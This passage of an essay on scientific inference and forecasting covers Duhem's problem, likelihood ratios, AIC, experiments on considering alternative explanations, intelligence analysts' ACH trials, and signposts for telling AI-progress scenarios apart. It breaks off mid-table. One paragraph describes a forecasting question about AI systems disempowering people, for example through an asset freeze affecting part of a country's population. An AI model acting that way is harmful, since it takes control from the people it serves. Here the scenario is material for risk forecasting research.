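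Weber admits that such an inference can be wrong. Astronomers who had just found Neptune must have thought an unseen planet was a good explanation of Mercury's orbit too, but no such planet existed. Still, the rule makes it harder to rescue a hypothesis without justification. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, distinguish the logical form of Duhem's problem from its epistemic form, where additional information matters. Logic alone doesn't show which assumption is wrong, but investigators usually have some idea which are weakest, and they can often check the one they want to blame. Astronomers could look for Neptune, and an AI forecaster who blames a missed prediction on a chip shortage can look for evidence of the shortage.

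### An incomplete list

Duhem's other objection was that physicists can never be sure they have thought of every possible hypothesis. He asked why light could not be something other than a swarm of particles or a wave in some medium, and the modern account of light matches neither description.

The biologist Douglas Fudge, who defended Platt in a 2014 retrospective, acknowledges that strong inference works only if we assume that the answer is one of a handful of reasonable explanations. He also quotes Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be true, which holds only if the original list was complete. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen similarly argued that, in inference to the best explanation, the best explanation on the list may only be the best of a bad lot.

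The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush argued that the list of hypotheses about DNA copying was complete, because a new molecule must contain all, some or none of an original strand. Weber disagrees, because a cell could conceivably break down the original and make two wholly new molecules. He thinks the list was good because few mechanisms fit what biologists already knew. Copying had to preserve the sequence of bases, and base pairing suggested that the existing DNA served as a template. On this view, a short list deserves trust when strong background knowledge has made it short, which is much less true of most forecasts about society.

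In 1990 the palaeontologist J. G. Johnson made the opposite complaint, that Chamberlin's list would be too long. He thought no laboratory has the resources to test every possible answer. In his experience, scientists weigh the possible answers quickly, test one, and change their minds if new facts require it. He accepted that a diverse scientific community might achieve over time what Chamberlin asked of one person. His objection to testing every hypothesis is fair, but writing them all down takes very little effort. When new facts arrive, a scientist who has kept the list can start with the other hypotheses on it.

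### Platt's evidence

O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that Platt did not compare fast and slow sciences to support his central claim. They also argue that scientists in some of his examples do not appear to have used strong inference when the history is told more accurately, and that other important advances came from different methods. They find his steps ambiguous as well, which makes it hard to say what following them faithfully would involve.

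Some experimental evidence counts against strong inference. McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, reviews an experiment in which people who ran strong tests were much less likely to find or approach the truth than people who ran simple tests of one false hypothesis. This does not show that working scientists would also do worse with strong tests, but Platt had no comparable experiment to support his method.

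Fudge does not really contest the history. He writes that Platt was not a philosopher in the academic sense and said nothing Karl Popper had not already said. He defends the paper on the grounds that it teaches a skill. It changed how he worked as a graduate student, and he gives it to every new member of his laboratory. He also counted 1,320 citations, many of them in psychology, ecology and business research. These show that people found the paper inspiring, but they don't measure whether it made their research faster.

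Fudge's best argument is the practical advice he adds for students. Before they design an experiment, he has them list what each hypothesis predicts, which may differ from what they expect. Then they ask whether the hypothesis could survive if the prediction failed. If Duhem was right, the answer is always yes, so a better question is what its supporters would have to assume to save it. With that change, the advice withstands all of these criticisms, although it no longer guarantees a decisive result.

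### Odds instead of exclusions

When no observation can exclude a hypothesis, an investigator can still use the likelihood ratio to work out how far each observation should shift belief. This ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Platt, however, distrusted numbers and wrote that one can catch phenomena in a logical box, which is coarse but strong, or in a mathematical box, which is fine-grained but flimsy.

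Sober explains it with an imaginary tuberculosis test, tried on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who do not. The result is positive for 997 of the first group and 2 of the second. A positive result is therefore 997/2, or about 499, times as probable if a person has tuberculosis as if they do not. A negative result is 998/3, or about 333, times as probable if a person does not have tuberculosis as if they do.

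The figure of 997 in 1,000 is the probability that a person with tuberculosis will test positive. It is not the probability that a person who tests positive has tuberculosis, which also depends on how common the disease is. Bayes' rule combines the two. In its odds form, the rule is:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

In symbols, for hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E:

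P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

Suppose that one person in 1,000 has tuberculosis and a doctor tests someone at random. The odds start at 1 to 999.

| Results so far | Odds of tuberculosis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One positive | About 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Two positives | About 249 to 1 | 99.6% |
| One positive, then one negative | About 1 to 667 | 0.15% |

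Counting people gives the same answer. Among a million people, 1,000 have the disease and 997 of them test positive, but so do 1,998 of the 999,000 healthy people. Only about a third of the positives are real. The calculation for two tests assumes that their errors are independent, which would be false if something in a patient's blood misled the test every time. If the errors are independent, even two positives don't rule out that the patient is healthy, but they make the disease very likely.

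Exclusion is the extreme case of this method. If a hypothesis gives an observation a probability of zero, the likelihood ratio against it is infinite, and the observation rules it out however probable it seemed before. If two hypotheses make an observation equally probable, the ratio is 1 and their relative odds stay the same, however exactly both predicted the observation. Platt's example is the Rydberg constant, which physicists use to calculate the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Bohr's theory of the atom and Schrödinger's later one predict exactly the same value for it, so even a perfect match with the measured value cannot help anyone choose between them.

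The starting odds are the most contentious part. A doctor who thought a coughing patient had a 10% chance of tuberculosis would reach 98% after one positive result, not 33%. For many hypotheses, nobody can point to a population that would supply the starting figure, so Sober prefers to report the likelihood ratio alone. Galileo had no objective prior probability that Jupiter had moons, but his observations were still strong evidence that it did. People who start with different odds can agree on how far the evidence should move them if they agree on the two likelihoods. Forecasters could use the rule in the same way to compare AI scenarios.

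Sober also uses likelihoods to answer Duhem. In his example, the doctor does not know whether the test came from Madison or from a rival company in Middleton, whose version was positive for 990 of 1,000 people with the disease and 5 of 1,000 without it. A positive result favours tuberculosis by a factor of about 499 if the test is from Madison and 198 if it is from Middleton, so it is strong evidence either way. But it is very weak evidence about which company made the test. If the patient has tuberculosis, the result favours Madison by a factor of only 997/990. The same observation can therefore be strong evidence about a hypothesis and very weak evidence about an auxiliary assumption, which some philosophers had thought impossible. The example works because each company had tried its test on 2,000 people whose condition it already knew, and people who make long-range forecasts seldom have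 comparable data.

Without such records, the numbers have to come from judgement. *Bayesian history of science* applies the method to four successive models of DNA that Watson and Crick considered. It takes evidence from historical sources and assigns each piece one of five probabilities, ranging from strongly consistent with a model to strongly inconsistent. The final double helix scores far higher than the earlier models. This example shows how to score a real dispute by degrees, but it only weakly supports the method, because anyone who assigns such scores today knows which model was accepted.

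### Ranking models by fit and complexity

Many hypotheses are too vague to have a likelihood of their own. Sober's example is the claim that the pressure of a gas in a closed chamber rises linearly with its temperature. Infinitely many straight lines fit that claim, and each gives the measurements a different probability. Statisticians call such a claim a model, meaning a hypothesis with adjustable parameters (here, the slope and height of the line).

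One way to compare models is to fit each to the data and see which comes closest. But a model with enough parameters can follow every accidental bump in the measurements, and it will then predict new measurements badly. The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to correct for this. His criterion, known as AIC, estimates how well a model will predict new data by combining its fit with a penalty for complexity. In its usual form:

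**AIC = 2k − 2 ln L**

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. Lower scores are better. Imagine that three models of the gas gave these results:

| Model | k | ln L | AIC | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | −50.0 | 106.0 | 64% |
| Simple curve | 4 | −49.6 | 107.2 | 35% |
| Wavy curve | 10 | −47.0 | 114.0 | 1% |

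The straight line has three parameters because the typical size of the errors counts as a parameter. The wavy curve fits best, but not by enough to justify seven more parameters. The weights in the last column are proportional to e^(−d/2), where *d* is the gap between a model's score and the best score. The simple curve has enough weight to remain a serious contender for now.

Elliott and Brook (2007), in *Revisiting Chamberlin*, connect Chamberlin's method to the dispute between model selection and null hypothesis testing. In null hypothesis testing, a researcher usually checks whether the data would be surprising if some factor had no effect. A researcher who rejects "no effect" has tested only one idea of their own, and may grow attached to it. Model selection requires the researcher to write down several models and treat them alike, as Chamberlin wanted. A model can also combine several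 causes, so "ice and river valleys" can compete with "ice alone". Elliott and Brook think people have often forgotten or misrepresented Chamberlin's core message, and they recommend his original paper for its attention to complexity and causality. His Great Lakes example also shows where model selection can mislead. If a geologist already believes all three causes were at work, estimating the size of each effect in a model that includes them all is more useful than picking a winning model.

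Neither likelihood ratios nor AIC can supply a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. The weights in the table add up to 100% because the calculation divides them among the listed models. Removing the straight line from the list raises the simple curve's weight from 35% to 97%, although the data and the curve are the same. Bayes' rule produces the same false confidence if an investigator divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses.

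Reserving some probability for "none of the above" is more honest, but the investigator then cannot say how that probability should change. Updating it requires knowing how probable the evidence is if every listed hypothesis is false, which depends on what the unlisted hypotheses are and how likely each one is. Sober asks how probable each specific alternative to Newton's theory is if the theory is false, and there is no objective answer. His tuberculosis example avoids this problem because a person either has the disease or does not.

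An investigator can at least check whether the best hypothesis predicted the observation well, and not just better than its rivals did. If one hypothesis gave an observation a probability of 1 in 1,000 and its rival gave it 1 in 100,000, the likelihood ratio is 100 in favour of the first, but both probabilities are low. That is a good reason to look for a third hypothesis, though improbable things do sometimes happen. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory decades before Einstein explained it, but they could not infer the better theory from the size of the misfit.

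## Does considering several stories improve judgement?

Chamberlin expected people to judge more fairly once they had developed several explanations, but he never tested this. Psychologists have since run relevant experiments, many of which support his advice to consider alternatives. The experiments also point to a danger in following this advice, because developing an explanation makes people more confident that it is true.

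### Explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely

In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it still thought it more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, list similar results for elections, sporting events and people's own success at anagrams. A week later, people in one study were still more confident in the theory they had explained.

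Derek Koehler reviewed these studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that when people explain something, they temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it would account for the evidence. This changes how they search for and interpret information, and they give other possibilities less weight. Tešić and Hahn note that people also believe some explanations, such as simple ones, more readily than others.

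Anyone who writes a scenario does what Koehler described, often for weeks. Chamberlin's method also requires it for every hypothesis on the list. He hoped that having several hypotheses would keep people from becoming too attached to one. Whether it does depends on how explaining a second outcome affects their judgement.

### A second explanation can undo the first

Telling people to be fair seems to achieve little. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) reported two experiments, with 150 participants in total, on how people interpret new evidence on social issues and how they check their impressions of someone's personality. Asking participants to be unbiased did not reduce bias, but getting them to consider the opposite possibility did.

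Other researchers found that the same remedy helps with other problems. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) began with a finding that people who were absolutely certain of an answer were wrong about 20% of the time, and showed that considering evidence against an answer reduced this kind of overconfidence. A suggested number tends to pull people's estimates towards it, but Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the pull was weaker when experts first listed arguments against the number.

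Most such experiments offered only two possibilities, so considering an alternative meant considering the opposite. Hirt and Markman tested what happens when there are more. They gave 307 students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, balanced to show no link between taking risks and performing well. Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why there might be no link. The students then estimated the correlation on a scale from −1 to 1.

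Students who explained nothing gave an average estimate of 0.32. The average was 0.65 for those who explained a positive link and −0.17 for those who explained a negative link. The groups that explained two of the relationships all averaged between 0.26 and 0.33, regardless of which two they explained or in what order.

Hirt and Markman then compared three accounts of this result, roughly as Platt advised. If students had simply averaged their two explanations, those who explained "negative" and "none" should have given lower estimates than those who explained "positive" and "none", but they did not. If the second explanation had confused them, they should have become less confident and chosen the middle of the scale, but this did not happen either. That left the third account, that a second explanation leads people to think of further possibilities for themselves.

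The clearest test involved 115 baseball fans in early summer 1993. They read about the seven teams in one division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first. Most of them first explained how the Expos might win, and some then explained how another team might win.

| What the fans explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
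| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to win. Explaining a Marlins win hardly lowered the estimate, presumably because the attempt only reminded fans how unlikely a win was. A forecaster may therefore gain nothing from comparing a favourite scenario with an implausible rival. Fans who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs also ranked a third team, the Phillies, higher than fans who explained only an Expos win. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it.

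These results are encouraging, but the second explanation only cancelled a bias that the experimenters had just created. Estimates returned to about the same level as those of people who had explained nothing, so the results don't show that people who consider several stories judge better than people who consider none. Cancelling the bias is still worthwhile for someone who has already written one scenario.

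The alternative did not have to be very different from the first story. In an experiment with 548 students and two fictional football teams, explaining a narrow win and then a big win by the same team corrected predictions as well as explaining a win by the other side. Students still remembered more facts in that team's favour, but their predictions no longer leaned towards it. Two scenarios that share a mechanism might similarly make a forecaster less sure of the outcome without leading them to question that mechanism.

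### When the probabilities add up to more than one

The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, but on average they ranked the Phillies slightly higher. If they had also given the Phillies 46%, only 8% would have remained for the other five teams. Hirt and Markman asked only about the Expos, so we don't know whether the fans' probabilities for all seven teams would have added up to 100%.

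When people judge the probabilities of several possibilities separately, the total is often too high. In two experiments that David Mandel published in 2005, students judged the probability of a terrorist attack as a single event and as two separate ones, an attack by al-Qaeda and an attack by people unconnected with it. On average, the two separate probabilities added up to 2.4 times the single one, although they covered the same events. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. To explain it, Amos Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge a possibility by the support they can think of for it, and that a more specific description brings more support to mind.

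The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same problem among experts. The main study in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which Collins describes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, ran for almost 20 years. Experts rated how likely each of three outcomes was, and their ratings were supposed to add up to ten. Tetlock also ran exercises in which experts considered many possible scenarios in detail, which inflated the total probability they assigned. This most affected the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and had forecast better in the main study. They could imagine how almost any scenario might come about, so they gave too many scenarios too much probability.

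An invented example shows why this matters for AI scenarios. A forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of runaway self-improvement by some date and a 60% chance that it will not happen by then. She then writes four scenarios about where it might happen first, and judges each one separately:

| Possibility | Separate judgement | After dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|
| First in an American company | 30% | 23% |
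| First in a Chinese company | 20% | 15% |
| First in a government project | 10% | 8% |
| First somewhere else | 10% | 8% |
| Not by that date | 60% | 46% |
| **Total** | **130%** | **100%** |

Her probabilities now add up to 130%. Dividing each one by 1.3 brings the total to 100% but leaves runaway self-improvement at 54% instead of 40%. The probability rose without any new evidence, because she split one side of the question into four scenarios and left the other side whole. If she had instead written four scenarios about why runaway self-improvement would not happen, its probability could have fallen.

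She could instead keep the 40% for the whole family and divide it among the four scenarios. Her answer then doesn't depend on how many stories she wrote, but this assumes that her first judgement was sound. Writing the scenarios might have reminded her of a real possibility she had overlooked, in which case 40% was too low. She should then be able to say what it was, and to check whether she has searched equally hard for possibilities on the other side.

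### A matrix for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have tried to turn the advice to consider alternatives into a procedure. Richards Heuer set out the best-known one, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which was based on articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986. After the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons, a 2004 law required American agencies to use structured techniques of this kind.

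An analyst using ACH first lists all the hypotheses and the relevant evidence. She draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis. A common scale runs from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She then removes evidence that is not diagnostic, which is evidence that fits all the hypotheses about equally well. Next she adds up only the negative ratings and treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely. Finally she checks whether the answer depends on a few items, reports her conclusions, and lists things to watch for in future.

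The advice to concentrate on diagnostic evidence agrees with the likelihood ratio, but the scoring rule does not. Imagine five independent pieces of evidence and two hypotheses that seemed equally likely at the start:

| Evidence | Rating under A | Rating under B | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 4 (each) | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

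ACH ranks B above A because B scores −1 and A scores −2. But each of the first four items is 1.8 times as probable under A, and the fifth is three times as probable under B. Together they favour A by 1.8⁴ ÷ 3, or about 3.5 to 1. ACH gives a different result because it ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Ignoring that evidence might suit a hypothesis that one observation could rule out, but few hypotheses in intelligence or AI forecasting are like that.

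Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, add that ACH gives no guidance on how to combine new evidence with earlier beliefs and leaves unclear what "consistent" means. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, note that analysts who rate items one at a time may not notice when some items depend on others. For example, five news articles based on one leak would fill five rows, as if they were separate pieces of evidence.

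### What the trials found

Early trials of ACH were small. Paul Lehner and colleagues tested 24 people and found that the method reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) among those with no experience of analysis. It did not reduce the bias among experienced analysts, who had shown less of it to begin with. Other researchers tested 27 junior engineers and nine groups of three students.

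Dhami and colleagues ran a larger trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged 14 months in the job. They randomly chose half to receive a half-day of ACH training and use the method, and let the rest use whatever approach they liked. Everyone had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew what share of the population each tribe made up, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he was from the Conda tribe, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

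Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH picked the Conda as the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 others whose answers the researchers could score. ACH therefore made almost no difference to the final choice, but it did change how analysts worked:

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all four hypotheses | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
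| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The third row is the most worrying because the tribes' shares of the population were the starting odds. ACH has no step for using them, so most of the trained analysts left them out. The trial found little of the bias that ACH is supposed to correct. Only four untrained analysts relied solely on evidence that fitted a hypothesis, and 14 of the untrained analysts drew a matrix like Heuer's without being told to. Many of the trained analysts also departed from the method, and only five based their answer on inconsistent evidence alone. The trial therefore measured the effect of half a day of ACH training, which may differ from the effect of following the method exactly.

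The same analysts gave a probability for each tribe. The four probabilities added up to 154% on average without ACH and 177% with it. When the experimenters asked only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to 98% without ACH and 95% with it. The analysts could apparently keep track of two possibilities but not four. Their probabilities for the tribes were wrong by an average of 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, so the trial gives no evidence that ACH helped and only weak evidence that it hurt.

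ACH did make trained analysts much better at rating how useful each trait was. The average correlation between their ratings and a statistical measure of usefulness was 0.68, against 0.17 for the others. But trained analysts who rated the traits well did not give noticeably more accurate probabilities than those who rated them badly. They could tell which evidence was important, but they did not learn from ACH how to combine it.

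A simple correction afterwards helped more than the training. The experimenters adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would each drop by five points. This reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. However, the same correction reduced the error of randomly generated answers from 33 points to 21. Much of the gain came from removing an impossible total, so the correction cannot replace knowledge of the question.

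Later trials have not shown that ACH improves judgement. Whitesmith found in 2019 that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence appeared. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 participants evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. The judgements of those who used ACH were no more coherent than those of participants who used no technique. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), participants gave more weight to evidence that a suspect was innocent, whether or not they used ACH. The researchers had expected them to favour evidence of guilt, so the bias that ACH was meant to correct was absent. Participants also did not apply ACH properly.

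### A tournament with real events

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, tested whether training helped people forecast real events whose outcomes were not yet known. An American intelligence research agency sponsored the tournament. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

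Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them not to expect too much change or give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid common errors such as overconfidence.

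Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Forecasters with scenario training did modestly better than those with no training, and those with probability training did slightly better still. Among people who worked alone, forecasts from the first week of a question scored 0.44 on average with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Forecasters who worked in teams also did better than those who worked alone.

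This is the best evidence that learning to consider more futures can improve real forecasts. We can't tell from it which part of the course helped, because people learned to generate possibilities and to check that their probabilities added up at the same time. Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that a training module on avoiding common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments, though it took less than an hour.

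### From months to years

The tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418, so forecasters could see how earlier questions had turned out and adjust. Someone who forecasts AI several years ahead gets much less feedback. The analysts in the ACH trial also had information that no AI forecaster has, namely a complete list of hypotheses and the probability of every piece of evidence under each one.

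The participants also had little at stake. A baseball fan who has spent a few minutes explaining an Expos win can easily change his mind, but someone who has published a scenario and defended it for two years may find this harder, as the lunar scientists in Mitroff's study did. However, fans who knew more about baseball were less affected by explaining an Expos win, so expertise may offer some protection, though probably less when the event has no precedent.

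Explaining a plausible alternative before settling on a probability has the strongest support, since it worked on several kinds of judgement and takes little effort. An AI forecaster should choose an alternative they find believable, preferably one with a different mechanism. Checking that the probabilities of exclusive possibilities add up to 100% is useful at any time horizon, because a larger total must be wrong whatever happens. Asking which evidence is diagnostic also seems sensible, although in the ACH trial it improved analysts' ratings of the evidence but not their answers. Heuer's scoring rule lacks good results, and its arithmetic is flawed.

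It is plausible that writing several long, detailed scenarios improves judgement, but this is mostly untested. The second explanations in these experiments were short, and Tetlock's exercises suggest that more detail can make every story seem too likely. Writers can reduce that risk by assigning probabilities to whole families of scenarios before adding details. Heuer's last step, naming what to watch for in future, is also largely untested. The tribes in the ACH trial were fictional, so there were no later events to test whether the analysts had chosen useful things to watch.

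## How can AI scenarios be written so that early observations tell them apart?

Intelligence analysts have a technique for deciding what to watch for. *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a short summary of it, advises them to identify the competing scenarios, list the events they would expect under each, and review the lists regularly. Ideally each scenario has two lists, one of signs that it is happening and one of signs that it is not. Slides by the consultancy Proactive Worldwide (2019), which draw on a textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, rank the signs by whether anyone can observe them, how well they separate the scenarios, and how early they appear.

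A list of expected events doesn't show how far people should change their minds when one of them happens. It can also become another way of collecting support for a favourite scenario, because many of the events may be just as likely under its rivals. Forecasters can reduce both problems by starting from causal mechanisms and attaching probabilities:

1. Define the scenario families by their mechanisms.
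2. Work out what each mechanism implies by a particular date.
3. Turn those implications into signposts, each with a threshold, a date and a source of data.
4. Before the date, have every side write down how probable each signpost is under each family.
5. Keep some probability for "none of these".
6. Set a date for reviewing the results.

### Four mechanisms with the same beginning

Toner and colleagues describe four mechanisms for AI research automation. In one of them, an explosion, AI might at first make research only about 20% more productive than people working alone. As AI systems take on harder work, the boost grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate for a while, but faster progress soon makes it possible, and human involvement falls towards zero.

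A fizzle can look the same for some time, but capabilities level off once the scientific returns become too small to keep the gains compounding.

Scenarios with very different outcomes can be hard to tell apart early on. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI capability, on some agreed measure, first takes 12 months to double. If each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, the second takes 9.6 months, the third takes 7.7, and in theory any number of doublings would fit into five years, though shortages of chips or electricity would presumably prevent that. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the one before, the fifth takes 29 months. But the second doubling takes 9.6 months in the first case and 15 in the other, and a rough measure of progress might not reveal the difference.

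The third mechanism is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up only part of a system. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then:

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

If AI does 90% of research work 100 times faster, research as a whole goes about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 10 times faster, because people would still need the same time for the other 10%. If AI can do only half the work, research can go at most twice as fast. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI that writes code and runs experiments but can't devise whole research programmes or operate data centres.

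They call the fourth mechanism, in which progress keeps creating new work for people, the expanding pie.

| Mechanism | Share of existing research tasks done by AI | Pace of AI progress | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises to nearly all | Keeps accelerating | Almost nothing |
| Fizzle | Rises | Slows early | Less, but with little gain in capability |
| Amdahl's law | Rises, then stalls | Rises, up to a limit | The tasks that AI can't do |
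| Expanding pie | Rises | May be very fast | New kinds of task |

All four mechanisms begin with AI doing more of the work, so the share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor way to tell them apart, however high it climbs. The pace of progress and the work left for people distinguish them better.

A forecaster could sort these mechanisms into three families: compounding acceleration (the explosion), early plateau (the fizzle), and bottlenecked progress, which covers both Amdahl's law and the expanding pie because people remain necessary in both. The families must be mutually exclusive for their probabilities to add up to 100%, but a bottleneck could delay an explosion for years, so one scenario could fit two families. One solution is to ask which family best describes a fixed period, such as the years through 2032.

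These families concern only AI research. AI that can improve itself might still need a lot of data, or slow trial and error, before it could do materials science or run a factory well. Scenarios about the wider economy therefore need further mechanisms, with their own signposts.

### From an expectation to a signpost

Someone who believes in compounding acceleration should expect AI assistance to speed up AI research and development a great deal within a few years. Forecasters call the size of this speed-up uplift. The company Anthropic has published one possible threshold. As Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, report, its safety policy refers to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. A signpost based on this idea might read:

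> By 31 December 2028, an independent research group has reported that AI progress ran at at least twice its average 2018–2024 pace for four quarters in a row, and that AI assistance accounts for the increase.

The requirement of four quarters guards against one lucky result. The group also needs a measure of pace, and could use the amount of computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers had been cutting that amount to a third each year, twice the pace would mean cutting it to a ninth each year, because they would make two such cuts in a year instead of one. A forecaster who expected a sixth would set the threshold too low.

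The last clause is the hardest to check. Chan and colleagues note that efficiency gains can come from better data or larger training runs as well as better algorithms, and the measurement doesn't distinguish these causes. The research group would need other evidence, such as trials that compare teams with and without AI tools.

The forecasters should also agree on which events would void the signpost. For example, a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips could slow AI development whichever family of scenarios was correct. If they list these events in advance, they can't later excuse a failed prediction by blaming some other auxiliary assumption.

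The Forecasting Research Institute tested a thorough way of writing such questions in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) about events that would change their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A team then turned the answers into 75 questions. For each question, the team considered several versions and imagined cases where the answer would be yes although the feared event had not happened, or no although it had. They also adjusted thresholds that made a yes or a no almost certain.

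One expert's worry about AI systems disempowering people became a question about whether specific harms would occur by 2030. The answer would be yes if, for example, an asset freeze by AI systems affected at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Anyone could check whether this had happened, but a similar loss of control that affected 0.9% of people would not count.

Small differences in a question's wording can change its answer. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight AI models to write short-term questions that would help people forecast 293 longer-term events. Different models often proposed similar questions. But among closely similar pairs in which both questions named a numerical threshold, 84% used different thresholds and 24% ended with different answers. Two forecasters who agree to watch "uplift" or "benchmark progress" may therefore have different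 thresholds in mind and reach different answers.

### Probabilities from every side

Each forecaster should estimate the probability of a signpost under every family of scenarios, including the ones they reject. Someone who expects fast progress has to estimate how likely a doubling would be if progress were bottlenecked. This is uncomfortable, but without that estimate they can't tell whether a doubling would be evidence for fast progress.

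Stating these probabilities in advance can also reveal a disagreement early. Suppose both sides put the probability of a doubling under compounding acceleration at 0.7, but one puts it at 0.3 under bottlenecked progress and the other at 0.6. A doubling would favour acceleration over bottlenecks by more than 2 to 1 for the first side, but by only about 1.2 to 1 for the second, which would barely change its view. They would do better to argue about this difference now than after a doubling, when each side would have a reason to choose the more convenient number.

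At the review date, the forecasters update their probabilities and check whether any void condition applies. If the result was unlikely under every scenario family, they should also look for a mechanism that the scenarios left out. They can replace resolved signposts with new ones, but they should keep the old probabilities on record.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster starts with probabilities of 0.30 for compounding acceleration, 0.40 for bottlenecked progress and 0.30 for early plateau. She considers two signposts with the same date. Signpost A is that AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development. Signpost B is that most current benchmarks are saturated, meaning that AI systems score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate them.

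She gives A a probability of 0.7 under compounding acceleration, and no higher because an explosion might begin too late to meet the deadline. Under early plateau she gives it 0.1. Bottlenecked progress contains two mechanisms, so she estimates each separately. Under Amdahl's law, a doubling is possible only if AI can speed up at least half the work, so she gives A 0.2. The expanding pie allows faster progress, so she gives A 0.4 there. She thinks the two mechanisms are equally likely, so she averages them to get 0.3 for bottlenecked progress.

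| Family | Starting probability | Probability of A under this family | If A happens | If A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding acceleration | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Bottlenecked progress | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Early plateau | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

To find the fourth column, she multiplies each scenario's starting probability by the probability of A under that scenario, which gives 0.21, 0.12 and 0.03. These add up to 0.36, the overall probability that A happens. Dividing each by 0.36 gives 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. She fills in the last column the same way, using the probabilities that A does not happen (0.3, 0.7 and 0.9) and dividing by 0.64.

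Seeing a doubling would raise her confidence in compounding acceleration nearly twofold, and seeing no doubling would cut it by more than half.

By contrast, she thinks Signpost B, the saturation of current benchmarks, will probably occur under any family of scenarios, because AI systems are already improving on these tests and the tests have a maximum score.

| Family | Starting probability | Probability of B under this family | If B happens | If B does not happen |
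|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding acceleration | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
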